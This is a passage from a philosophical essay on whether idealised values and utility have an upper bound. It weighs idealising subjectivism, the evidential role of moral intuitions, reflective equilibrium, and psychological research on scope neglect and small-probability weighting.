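Carlsmith allows that these problems may matter less than they seem, because different ways of idealising him might produce the same values. Even if they don't, hardly any plausible idealised version of him ends up devoted to eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that eating bricks would be a mistake. But that kind of agreement is unlikely to help with the stranger. Thoughtful people already disagree about whether utility has an upper limit, and it is easy to imagine one person's idealised selves disagreeing in the same way.

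His last objection is that idealising subjectivism makes people too passive. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have it. You would try to do what you should, but what you should do is whatever you would do, so you have to choose something without looking up the answer. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that they can reject even an idealised self that every procedure agrees on. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith told him he didn't have to obey it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such choices can avoid being arbitrary. If he is right about them, a person who wonders whether their idealised utility is bounded may be asking about something they haven't decided yet.

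### Truth-maker, expert or adviser

Someone who says "my idealised values are unbounded" could be making quite different claims, depending on what idealised values are for.

For an idealising subjectivist, a claim about value is true if it fits the speaker's idealised values, meaning the values that extrapolating the speaker's present mind would produce. Arbital compares the result of this extrapolation to the number of apples on a table. You can miscount the apples, and swallowing a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add one. Likewise, the result of extrapolating your present mind is fixed even though you can't work it out, so you can make a claim about value sincerely and still be wrong.

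If the statement is true, then for any chance above zero, there is some good large enough that the speaker ought to give up five dollars for that chance of it. Refusing would be a mistake by the speaker's own standards, even if it felt natural. The statement could fail because the speaker's idealised values have a ceiling or don't form a utility function at all. It could also fail because equally good idealisations disagree, in which case "my idealised values" doesn't refer to anything definite.

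It is also possible to treat an idealised self as an expert whose opinion you are trying to predict. A good doctor's diagnosis is worth having because the doctor is likely to be right, and nobody supposes that the diagnosis causes the illness. On this view, "my idealised values are unbounded" is a forecast of what the expert would say, and the expert could still be mistaken. Suppose you are 80% sure that your idealised self would reject a ceiling, and you think it gets such questions right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Your confidence that there really is no ceiling should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If you thought it did no better than a coin toss, the forecast would tell you nothing. (The figures are invented.)

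Moral realists think that some things are good whatever anyone's attitudes are, so for them idealised values are at most evidence of what is good. Enoch's watch analogy is no problem for realists, because they believe there are independent facts about what is good, just as there are about the time. But they need a reason to think that reflection makes people better at discovering those facts. A realist could grant that Yudkowsky's idealised values are unbounded and still think there is a limit to how good outcomes can get, because reflection might only have made a mistaken starting point more consistent. If one person's idealised values are bounded and another's aren't, a subjectivist can say that each of them is right about what is valuable for them, whereas a realist thinks that at least one of them is wrong if they disagree about how good outcomes can get.

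Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how small a part of the world he is. The ghost is no cleverer than he is, which makes him trust it more. He can also imagine it making copies of itself and founding a civilisation that explores new kinds of minds. He would be inclined to defer to this civilisation at first, but would become less sure as it grew harder to understand. Someone who thinks like this would take "my idealised values are unbounded" as a report of what one adviser would say. They would still have to decide how far to follow that advice, and could give some weight to their present reluctance to make the sacrifices it calls for.

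Yudkowsky suggests giving more weight to the warnings of a very distant self than to its instructions. If there is an 80% chance that your far-off self will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons you can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecake but a poor reason to fill your life with it. "Pay the stranger" sounds like an instruction, so by this rule you would need to be very sure of the extrapolation before obeying. But the same self might say "don't throw away a chance to save all those people", which sounds like a warning. The rule is therefore clear only when you can tell which option counts as leaving things alone.

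### An interim view

Another of Carlsmith's readers wondered whether idealising subjectivism is only a placeholder until people understand morality better. The reader compared it to saying that you should believe whatever an idealised version of you would believe about mathematics. That might have been useful advice when people were badly confused about mathematics, but it is a poor account of what mathematics is.

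Carlsmith once held something like this himself. He reasoned that there were three possibilities. If value is independent of us and idealised people always recognise it, following your idealised values leads you to the truth. If value is independent and idealised people can miss it, following them is still the best you can do. And if idealising subjectivism is correct, you can't go wrong by following them. In all three cases, the advice is to reflect as well as you can and go with the result.

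He later became less comfortable with this neutral approach, partly because "reflect as well as you can" turned out not to specify a single procedure. His views about what morality is also kept affecting his views about what to do. Both difficulties arise with the stranger. A realist and a subjectivist can each ask what they would think about a ceiling after long reflection. But if reflection seems to be turning them into somebody else, the realist has to ask whether that person sees value more accurately, and the subjectivist whether that person still speaks for them.

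The comparison with mathematics also suggests a limit to what the placeholder can do. An ideal mathematician would believe that there are infinitely many primes, but the reason to believe it is the proof, and anyone who can follow the proof doesn't need to appeal to the ideal mathematician. Similarly, an idealised self would presumably accept or reject a ceiling on utility because of particular arguments and intuitions, which people can start examining now.

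## What an intuition about value is evidence of

English speakers who hear "the child seems sleeping" can tell at once that something is wrong with it, even if they can't name the rule it breaks. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think a grammar in the speaker's mind produces such reactions, so they use the reactions as evidence about that grammar. Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, compare this method with the way philosophers describe an imaginary case and ask what seems true of it.

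With the refusal intuition, it is less obvious what the reaction is evidence of. There are at least four candidates:

- a moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, namely that paying the stranger would be a mistake
- the content of a concept, in that the person's idea of a reasonable sacrifice doesn't cover paying
- a present disposition to refuse if a stranger made the offer today
- idealised values, in that the person would still be against paying after learning more and thinking consistently for long enough

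The same reaction can be strong evidence of one of these and weak evidence of another. If you always walk past people who ask for money in the street, you can be nearly certain that you would refuse today, but your habit is weak evidence of the others.

### Concepts and outside facts

Pust and Goldman (1998), in *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence*, argue that intuitions are evidence about a person's own concepts. They hold that a kind of mental state is a basic source of evidence only if states of that kind reliably indicate that their contents are true. Intuitions about one's own concepts meet this condition, because part of having a concept is tending to apply it in line with its content. Suppose someone hears about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one, and diverting it seems permissible to them. Their concept of permissibility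 then very probably covers that act, since the concept is what made it seem permissible.

Goldman, in *Philosophical intuitions*, also points out that philosophers give imaginary cases as much weight as real ones. That would be odd if they were studying natural phenomena, since a chemist can't learn about gold from an imagined sample. It makes sense if they are studying concepts, which apply to imagined cases as easily as to real ones. But a moral realist has another explanation. If a moral principle is supposed to hold in every possible case, an imaginary counterexample refutes it as well as a real one would.

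The realist still has to explain how intuitions could reliably match facts outside the mind, and Pust and Goldman know of no good explanation. Stich and Tobia agree that this is puzzling, but don't think it is a compelling reason for doubt. For most of history nobody could explain how perception worked either, and mathematicians' reliance on intuition is still unexplained.

Gilbert Harman argued more directly against moral intuitions, and Pust (2001) sets out and criticises his argument in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*. If you see children setting fire to a cat, you judge at once that it is wrong. To explain that judgement, we need only suppose that you tacitly accept certain moral principles and applied them. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. The best explanation of a physicist's observation, by contrast, includes something in the physical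 world as well as the physicist's psychology. Harman concludes that moral judgements don't support moral theories in the way that observations support physical ones.

Pust replies that the argument defeats itself. It assumes that we are justified in believing only claims about which judgements we make and claims that help to explain those judgements. But we could also explain people's judgements about justification without supposing that any of them are true. So if the assumption is true, nobody is justified in believing it.

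### From concepts to values

Two people can share a concept and still value different things. Someone who loves coffee and someone who hates it both know what "delicious" means. When coffee seems delicious to one of them, that is evidence of their taste rather than of what they mean by the word. Mennen and Yudkowsky presumably also mean the same thing by "better", and they can disagree about whether utility has an upper bound without either of them misusing the word.

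Part of Pust and Goldman's reasoning applies to values, but their conclusion doesn't apply as it stands. Intuitions are good evidence about concepts because concepts help to produce them. A person's present dispositions also help to produce intuitions. Idealised values can't do so directly, because they are what the person would value after a process that may never take place.

The intuition and your idealised values have to share a cause, as a barometer reading and a storm do. A storm can't move the needle before it arrives, but low pressure can move the needle now and bring the storm later. Some lasting feature of how you care about other people might likewise make refusing seem right today and also shape what you would value after long reflection. If so, the intuition that you should refuse is evidence of your idealised values, but not if it comes from something that reflection would remove,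 such as confusing one enormous number with another.

Harman's argument is much less damaging to claims about idealised values than to claims about independent moral facts. If a judgement comes from principles that a person tacitly accepts, that may be a reason to doubt that it matches an independent moral fact. But it also makes the judgement useful evidence about the person's idealised values, because their reflection would start from those principles.

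Stich and Tobia survey experiments in which people's reactions to thought experiments varied with their culture, the order of the cases and whether a hand sanitiser was nearby. They caution that it is unclear how well these findings replicate, and note that some of them matter less if intuitions are evidence about concepts rather than moral facts. The table extends their comparison to idealised values and adds evolutionary explanations.

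| Finding | Evidence of a moral fact | Evidence of the person's concept | Evidence of their idealised values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer changes with the order of the cases | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| People from another culture answer differently | Weaker | Unaffected, since their concept may differ | Mostly unaffected, since their values may differ |
| Natural selection explains the reaction | Weaker, unless selection favoured true moral beliefs | Unaffected | Weaker only if reflection would remove the reaction |

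Natural selection probably explains why parents love their children more than other people's, but few parents would love their own children less after learning this. A debunking explanation that troubles a realist may therefore leave a subjectivist's evidence intact.

### A Bayesian example

Suppose you think it equally likely that your idealised values are bounded or not, and then notice that you have the refusal intuition. How far this should change your mind depends on how likely you were to have the intuition in each case. Say the probability is 0.95 if your idealised values are bounded and 0.2 otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, your credence in boundedness should rise to

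(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose you learn that nearly everybody comes to distrust offers that sound too good to be true, and that this distrust would make refusing seem right whatever the shape of your idealised values. You might then raise the second probability from 0.2 to 0.9, which should lower your credence to 0.475/0.925, or about 0.51. The intuition still feels just as strong, but it is now almost no evidence, because you would probably have had it anyway.

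A debunking explanation raises that second probability. If the probability rises to 0.95, your credence returns to 0.5, where it started. It doesn't fall below that, because explaining away a reason to believe in a ceiling isn't a reason to believe there is none. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, illustrates the difference with incest. Evidence that culture or biology produced your sense that incest is wrong is a reason not to rely on that sense, but it isn't evidence that incest is permissible.

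The calculation uses the fact that you have the intuition as evidence, rather than the intuition's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these two uses. If you instead took it as given that you should refuse, because that is how it seems, it could no longer matter where the intuition came from.

"Otherwise" also covers more than one possibility, since after reflection you might ignore very small probabilities instead of having unbounded utility. This makes the refusal intuition better evidence against unbounded utility than for a bound. Suppose your initial credence is 0.5 in a bound, 0.25 in unbounded utility and 0.25 in ignoring small probabilities, and the probability of having the intuition is 0.95, 0.2 and 0.95 in the three cases. Your credence in a bound then rises only to about 0.62, while your credence in unbounded utility drops from 0.25 to about 0.07.

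Other intuitions belong in the calculation as well. Suppose you would have a 0.9 probability of feeling that more life is always better if your idealised values aren't bounded, and 0.6 if they are. (The feeling is still fairly likely with a bound because utility can keep rising below a ceiling.) In the simple version with two possibilities, and assuming that neither intuition affects how likely the other is, having both should leave you at about 0.76 in favour of a bound. If the refusal intuition has been debunked, you should be at about 0.41. All these figures are invented, but people who disagree about the refusal intuition often disagree about how likely it would be if your values weren't bounded, and it helps to say so.

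### Evidence and material

A poll of how people will vote is evidence of an election's result, whereas the ballots produce it. We can disregard the poll if the pollsters asked a leading question, but a ballot counts even if the voter had a silly reason for it.

The refusal intuition can play both roles. It is evidence of your idealised values if it helps to predict where reflection would take you. It is also one of the attitudes that reflection would have to start from. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky describes the project of morality in this second way, as "renormalizing intuition". He counts among our intuitions the ones about how to settle conflicts between intuitions and how to turn them into general principles. He writes that removing every intuition would leave you with a rock, not an ideal philosopher, and that keeping only the ones about particular cases would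 leave you running in circles.

Suppose you trace your refusal to childhood warnings about con men. It would then be weaker evidence that your idealised values are bounded. But you might still decide to keep the attitude, just as someone who learned kindness from their parents can go on endorsing it after realising where it came from. Or you might conclude that it was only ever about con men, and drop it when Omega makes an honest offer. The attitude's origin doesn't settle which response is right, and people have no agreed rules for rejecting attitudes.

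If you confuse the two roles, you can count an intuition twice. For example, you might take your refusal as a sign that your idealised values are bounded, and then hold to it more firmly during reflection because you expect reflection to support it. This would make your prediction more likely to come true.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls called one way of working with intuitions "reflective equilibrium". You start from your considered judgements and look for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you are readier to give up, and continue until all your judgements and principles fit together. Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow form of the method, which uses only moral judgements and principles, from a wide form, which also uses background theories about, for example, persons and society.

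In the case of the stranger's offer, a narrow equilibrium would have to reconcile the refusal with principles such as "every life matters equally". A wide equilibrium would also consider the impossibility proofs and the experiments in which people respond almost equally to very different numbers of lives.

Critics often say the method only makes our prejudices consistent. Peter Singer objected that many of our judgements may be left over from discarded religions and old customs, so fitting them shouldn't count in a moral theory's favour. Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs cohere doesn't make them credible unless some of them were credible to begin with, since a work of fiction can be coherent too. Huemer quotes a similar objection from Sharon Street, who compares reflection on contaminated judgements to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

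Huemer replies with the example of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each give a different one. At least four of the six must be wrong, but the detective can still be fairly confident of the number that two people gave, because they are unlikely to have agreed on it by chance. Huemer argues that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might similarly be able to pick them out, because they would fit together and the rest mostly wouldn't.

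But agreement among intuitions is strong evidence only if they arise independently. A general dislike of long odds could have produced all three refusals: of the stranger's offer, of Aumann's gamble and of the devil's last ticket. Their agreement therefore supports a ceiling less than agreement among independent intuitions would.

Huemer also points out that we don't have to judge intuitions only by other intuitions, because facts about an intuition's origin, including non-moral facts, can be a reason to distrust it. He would discount intuitions that favour oneself, flatter one's own culture or would have helped one's ancestors to reproduce. The refusal intuition favours the person who has it, since refusing lets them keep five dollars, but this is a weak reason to distrust it. Mennen expects people to be just as cautious when choosing between 10^100 lives for certain and a gamble on 10^102,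 where none of their own money is at stake.

The charge of tidying prejudice also has less force if there are no moral facts to miss. For an idealising subjectivist, a carefully tidied set of attitudes may simply be a person's values. Part of the charge remains, because tidying can preserve attitudes that depend on a mistake about ordinary facts. Brandt meant his cognitive psychotherapy to correct such mistakes.

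### Whether to overrule the refusal

The reader of Mennen's post who brought up reflective equilibrium thought that when we use arguments to decide whether to accept a counterintuitive conclusion, it is no use recording our current intuition "as if that settles the matter". He wasn't defending linear utility in particular. A thousand lives at risk may feel as urgent as ten thousand, but people think about it and try to correct the feeling. He admitted that he often failed to correct it, and that he would probably give the same amount to charity if the best charities were ten times as effective. But he denied that this showed his real ethics were indifferent to the number of lives.

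Mennen answered that overruling an intuition requires an explicit reason. We have such a reason to value saving 10,000 lives ten times as much as saving 1,000. Both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population, so any other ratio would mean that the value of each additional life changes sharply right around the present population. We can tell that it doesn't, because a few thousand more or fewer people wouldn't change how we compare the two rescues.

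A calculation shows how strong this reason is at ordinary scales. Even if the value of lives grows only with the logarithm of their number, adding 10,000 lives to a population of eight billion is worth about 9.999994 times as much as adding 1,000. Logarithmic value therefore can't explain why someone would care much less than ten times as much about the larger group. But adding 10^102 lives to the same population is worth only about 1.02 times as much on this logarithmic scale as adding 10^100, not a hundred times as much. The argument from small changes doesn't apply to such a case, and Mennen had seen no other argument for proportional value there that he found compelling.

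His answer works against the claim that correcting our feelings about thousands of lives commits us to linear utility everywhere. It doesn't support a ceiling on utility, since the logarithm in the example has none. It also assumes that the lives at stake are many compared with the lives that exist anyway. Mennen considers the possibility that we can influence only a tiny part of a vast multiverse, in which case even an enormous number of lives might be a small change. He is sympathetic to this argument, but isn't convinced that we can influence only a tiny part of what we value. Even if the argument is correct, it would make utility nearly linear only for the choices we face, not for every possible number of lives.

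Kowalczyk's rescue case comes closer to the kind of reason Mennen asked for. It relies on giving every person a better chance of survival, and it applies to islands of any size. Someone who accepts it has an explicit reason to overrule a refusal at astronomical numbers, at least when the people whose lives are at stake already exist.

Mennen also disputed that people who discuss the stranger are trying to decide whether to overrule their intuition. If they were, they would consider the puzzle solved once they multiplied the probability by the payoff and found that paying came out far ahead, but hardly anyone does. This is good evidence that people hold the intuition firmly. That makes their refusal to pay more likely to survive reflection, but it isn't a reason to think that it should.

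Another reader argued that, since people don't have utility functions, they can only make their preferences more consistent, and should do so while staying as close to normal as possible. He thought this meant choosing a bounded function, because he considered agreeing to pay the stranger insane. But one reaction can't show which function is closest to normal, since most people wouldn't call the bounded agent's choice in the distant-galaxy case normal either.

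### Cases against principles

People who refuse the stranger usually appeal to the case itself, while defenders of unbounded utility more often appeal to a principle. Yudkowsky defends the principle by arguing that our reactions to cases don't take quantities into account. In one study he cites, people gave more towards saving one sick child than towards saving a group of eight. It is simpler to conclude that the brain doesn't multiply than that other children's good fortune makes a child's rescue less valuable. If their good fortune did that, the billions of other children in the world should already have had that effect. He asks how going from 1,329,342,409 happy children to 1,329,342,410 could be a large improvement if seven more would make things somewhat worse.

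This is convincing about the eight children, but a bounded function like n/(n + k) with k = 10^100 passes the same test, because it is almost linear at that scale.

Yudkowsky lists seven things that "utilitarianism" might mean and accepts four of them without reservation. He agrees that a 50% chance of something bad should count half as much as the certainty of it, that two harms are worse than one, and that two separate harms of the same kind are exactly twice as bad as one. He also agrees that, for any great harm and any much smaller one, a small enough chance of the great harm is preferable to the certainty of the smaller one. An agent whose utility has a ceiling and a floor can accept all of these except that two harms are exactly twice as bad as one, and at ordinary scales it can come very close even to that.

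Yudkowsky argues that the value of saving lives is exactly proportional to their number, because the choice to save one life shouldn't depend on how many others exist, and 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 whatever you add to both sides. The arithmetic is undeniable for numbers of lives, but it doesn't settle whether the value of a life stays the same as the number grows, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky is relying on an intuition about a principle. He wouldn't deny this, since he regards even the basic rules of logic as intuitions that still seem right after people have examined them.

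Huemer gives a reason to trust such abstract principles more than reactions to cases. Vivid cases arouse emotions, evolution is likely to have shaped our attitudes to specific kinds of behaviour, and cultures have detailed rules about matters such as whom to marry. These influences have little to do with very abstract claims. For example, he thinks biology is unlikely to have influenced our views on whether values add up.

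Abstract claims have their own weakness, which Huemer calls overgeneralisation. We judge them by the cases that come to mind most easily. For example, the principle that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first seems obvious, but it loses its appeal once people hear Huemer's story of two assassins who shoot at the same victim. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but if Lefty hadn't fired, Righty's bullet would have done it. Lefty's shot therefore caused the death, even though the victim would have died without it.

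The intuition that "twice as many lives are twice as good" could fail in the same way, because the cases that come to mind are lifeboats and hospitals, not civilisations of 10^102 people. This is close to Mennen's answer to his reader. But the refusal intuition may be less reliable still, because it covers every offer, "however vast", and someone who has imagined a few offers from a suspicious stranger has not considered the rest. Huemer thinks that mid-level generalisations like this combine two problems, because they are concrete enough to trigger our biases and general enough to go beyond the cases we have considered.

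Huemer is a moral realist, and his ranking doesn't transfer entirely to idealised values. After full reflection, a person might keep a bias that evolution or culture produced, such as love for their own children. Overgeneralisation is a problem for both views, because a principle that you would drop on hearing the right counterexample is a poor guide to moral facts and unlikely to be among your idealised values.

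### Transitivity and dominance

Huemer most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which restrict how moral judgements can fit together without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. His examples include transitivity and the claim that adding something valuable to a situation, without making anything else worse, makes the situation better. The second example resembles a simple form of dominance.

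Neither claim favours linear utility, because a bounded agent ranks outcomes transitively and n/(n + k) rises with every extra life. Huemer also includes the rule that if you may do one thing, and may do another given that you have done the first, then you may do both. Applied repeatedly to Omega's offers, it implies that if each trade is acceptable after the earlier ones, so is the whole series, which ends in almost certain death within the hour. Under this rule, anyone who rejects the series has to refuse at least one trade, but the rule doesn't determine which one, or whether the reason should be a ceiling on utility.

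The formal principles are intuitions too, so the dispute isn't between intuition and logic. They are unusually good intuitions, but people still have to decide how much weight to give them. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, someone could react to the devil's tickets by doubting transitivity, as others came to doubt the principle about causes after hearing about Lefty and Righty. Most people instead go on thinking that "better than" is transitive and look for the mistake elsewhere.

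That is some evidence that transitivity would survive their reflection, but a false principle can stay obvious too, as the one about sets does. Dominance needs more care, because what seems obvious about a raffle with a few prizes may be false of one with infinitely many prizes, like the one in Christiano's proof.

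## Intuitions about very large numbers and very small probabilities

The main debunking explanation of the refusal intuition appeals to what psychologists call scope neglect, the tendency to respond almost equally to quantities that differ greatly in size. Nobody can picture a googolplex of people, and few of us can picture a million, so someone who feels that no number of lives would make it right to pay the stranger may not have grasped how large the number is.

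### Birds, refugees and patients

The best-known experiment on scope neglect followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon could expect a damages claim based on surveys of what people would pay to prevent such harm, and hired economists to study whether these surveys give valid answers. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked three groups of people in two shopping malls what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating waterfowl. Conceptually's *Scope insensitivity* lists the mean answers as $80, $78 and $88, in that order. The median was $25 in all three groups. Going by the means, people valued each bird at 4 cents in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the last.

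Exxon stood to gain from this result, though Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, says the company didn't influence what they studied or how. Money is also an awkward measure of concern, because someone who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to give for 200,000, and many people may just have named the sum they usually donate. But a limited budget doesn't explain why the median stayed at $25, since most people who can give $25 can also give $30.

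*Scope Insensitivity* suggests that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feelings about this image determine how much they offer to pay. The image is the same in every group, so the number of birds hardly matters. The essay also mentions a survey in which people would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked about human lives instead, and kept the number of lives saved the same. In their first study, 54 economics students played a government official choosing between aid programmes. Two programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with programmes for roads or jobs at home, but not with each other. On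 a scale from −6 to 6, they slightly preferred the small-camp programme to the domestic ones (0.45) and the domestic ones to the large-camp programme (−0.20). Nearly all then said that both refugee programmes would save the same number of people, yet 44% still thought it better to save lives in the smaller camp.

In the second study, students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive. They would send it to a small camp 93% of the time, but to a large one only 59% of the time. The third study asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the answer rose with the number of people the disease killed:

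| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths in the previous year | 15,000 | 160,000 | 290,000 |
| Median number of lives these students required | 9,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Lives saved in the later ranking task | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

Another 28% required the same number for each disease, and their median answer was only 100. The researchers then told everyone how many lives each treatment would save and asked them to rank the treatments. Most students ranked the treatment that saved the most lives first, and only 16% ranked the treatments by the share of patients saved. Much of the neglect therefore disappeared once people could compare the treatments directly.

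In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 participants in total. Both attempts to replicate the second study succeeded, but all three attempts at the first found the opposite of the original result, with people preferring to save a smaller share of a larger group. People respond to more than the number of lives, but the direction of the error seems to depend on how the experimenter sets up the comparison.

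The idea that feelings crowd out numbers also has only modest support. In one test, the value of a gift mattered less to people when the gift was music books, which stir some feeling, than when it was cash. A later replication found the same pattern, but the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* records the replication's overall outcome as mixed.

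### Would someone who neglects scope refuse every offer?

People can care less than proportionally about large numbers and still pay the stranger if he offers enough. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a war with nine times as many deaths as another seemed only about three times as large, which is consistent with a square-root curve. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, surveys that ask how much people would pay usually produce a logarithmic curve, in which multiplying the scope by a given factor adds a fixed amount. Neither curve has an upper limit, so a large enough offer would still persuade people whose concern kept following either one.

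Scope neglect can explain why a person refuses at every stake only if their response stops rising at some point. This could happen because they react to a mental image and ignore the number, or because of a physical limit in the brain. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (Yukalov, 2021) mentions an argument that subjective value must stop rising somewhere because neurons can fire only so fast. If that is right, everybody's feelings have a ceiling, including those of people whose idealised values have none. People would then be nearly as likely to have the refusal intuition whether or not their idealised values had a ceiling, so the intuition would be weak evidence about those values.

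The two ceilings would also be in very different places. In the bird survey, people's answers barely rose between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. A bound on utility compatible with caring about everyone alive today has to be far higher than that, and the bounded agent in the running example has k = 10^100. Hearing "a googolplex of lives" probably feels much the same as hearing "a trillion". Your feelings can't be a response to the value of lives levelling off around 10^100, because they stop changing with the number long before that.

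Even when people can follow the numbers, they can't easily tell whether a slowly growing total has a limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10^43 to pass 100, so someone adding it by hand would soon be convinced that it was approaching one. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … looks similar at first but never reaches 1.65. Someone who imagines improving a utopia step by step, and finds that the improvements seem to approach an optimum, has the same problem. They can tell that the steps are getting smaller, but not whether they shrink fast enough for the total to have a limit.

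The experiments fit the stranger's offer less well in another respect. In the studies that did find numbing, people undervalued a rescue when it saved only a small share of the people in danger, but the stranger offers to save everyone he mentions. If people judge a rescue by the share it saves, his offer should look especially good to them.

Numbing also depends on presentation. When researchers in the study of wars gave the same totals as deaths per day instead of per war, people's responses became almost exactly proportional to the numbers. If a similar rewording made people willing to pay the stranger, that would be strong evidence that they had refused because they couldn't grasp the stakes. But it is hard to think of a rewording that would work for 3↑↑↑3 deaths, since even spread over the age of the universe they would come to an unimaginable number per second.

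### How people weigh small chances

The stranger's probability is as hard to grasp as his number. At the probabilities psychologists have mostly studied, people treat small chances as larger than they are. If they instead treated them as smaller, that could explain why they refuse the stranger.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's paper on cumulative prospect theory (1992) estimated how 25 graduate students weighed the chances in gambles for money. For gains, they described the students' choices with a weight of

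w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

for a chance p of winning. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 10% chance gets about 19%. This fits the popularity of lottery tickets. If the formula held all the way down, a one-in-a-million chance would count as roughly one in 4,600, and the stranger would find customers everywhere.

The St. Petersburg game shows the same difficulty. Yukalov cites several experiments in which people would pay only modest amounts to play, and reports the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy's finding that prospect theory makes their caution harder to explain. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the felt value of a prize grows as its size to the power 0.88. Each further toss doubles the prize, which multiplies its felt value by 2^0.88 but divides its decision weight by only about 2^0.61. Each prize therefore contributes about 2^0.27, or 1.2, times as much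 as the one before, and the total is infinite. If people had used the true probabilities, diminishing returns would have made the total finite.

But Tversky and Kahneman didn't include chances below 1% in their gambles, and they had warned in their original paper on prospect theory (1979) that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) found both reactions in an experiment on insurance. When participants faced a 1% risk of a loss, some bid nothing for cover while others bid much more than the expected loss.

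The refusal may come from a habit of ignoring very small probabilities, which works like Buffon's cut-off. But neither the habit nor the cut-off explains why people also turn down Mennen's 10% gamble.

One of Mennen's readers thought the habit reasonable. You ignore the chance that lightning or a meteor will kill you before you finish deciding about the stranger, the reader argued, so you needn't consider a chance that is vastly smaller. But you can reasonably ignore the lightning, however likely it is, because paying doesn't change your chance of being struck and so doesn't affect which choice is better. If handing over five dollars protected you from lightning, you would at least want to know the odds. The stranger's claim matters only because the outcome is supposed to depend on what you do.

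### Can intuitions about huge numbers be trusted?

Philosophers have argued about this mostly when discussing the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Many people find this absurd. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), replies that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, so they shouldn't expect their intuitions about populations of that size to be correct.

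Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), partly on similar grounds. He says that our state of mind when we try to imagine a billion years is hardly different from when we try to imagine a million. He adds that people are bad at seeing how small quantities add up. Few would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times.

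Theron Pummer's *Intuitions about Large Number Cases* (2013) defends a common intuition about large numbers. Pummer asks whether some number of very mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people think not. Pummer agrees that we can't imagine such large numbers, but argues that this answer has decent intuitive support that doesn't depend on imagining them.

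The dispute continues over a similar case from Yudkowsky, a choice between one person being tortured and an unfathomable number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky thought the torture was preferable, and Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also sides with the utilitarians in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

People can know things about numbers they can't picture. You know that no even number above 2 is prime, including ones with a googolplex of digits, because every such number is divisible by 2. Similarly, someone could be justified in thinking that no number of lives would be enough if they had a reason that applied at every size. For the hangnails, the reason might be that mild pains and torture differ in kind, so no amount of mild pain adds up to torture. Such a reason is harder to find for refusing the stranger's offer, because the lives he promises to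 save matter in the same way as any others. A life is worth far more than five dollars, and a googolplex of lives doesn't look like a lesser kind of good. The refuser could instead say that the chance is too small to count, or that there is a limit to how much good outcomes can matter. But the intuition was supposed to be evidence for that limit, so the limit can't also be the reason to trust the intuition.

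Broome's advice also applies to intuitions on the other side. Yudkowsky's comparison between living forever and living a googolplex years involves numbers as far beyond his grasp as the stranger's are beyond ours. If we set aside every intuition about such numbers, only our views about ordinary cases remain. The linear agent and the bounded agent with k = 10^100 behave almost identically in those cases, so we can't tell from them which agent we resemble. Distrusting large-number intuitions therefore doesn't support linear utility, though people often argue that it does.

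The love of life without limit has the advantage that scope neglect doesn't explain it. Scope neglect makes large differences seem smaller than they are, so it would make people underestimate how much better 10^100 years of life are than 10^50. Someone who still finds the difference enormous has more likely reasoned that one more good year is always worth having, and that a number with many more zeros means many more years. Their intuition about the vast lifespan then carries no more weight than that reasoning.

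A different weakness does affect part of the case against a ceiling. In the Lifespan Dilemma, turning down any one of Omega's trades seems absurd, but perhaps only because such a small drop in the chance of survival feels like no drop at all. People may underestimate how these drops add up, as they do with the folded paper. The result of accepting every trade is harder to misjudge, because anyone can understand being practically certain to die within the hour. So discounting reactions that depend on misjudging small quantities weakens the appeal of the individual trades more than it weakens the intuition against the final gamble.

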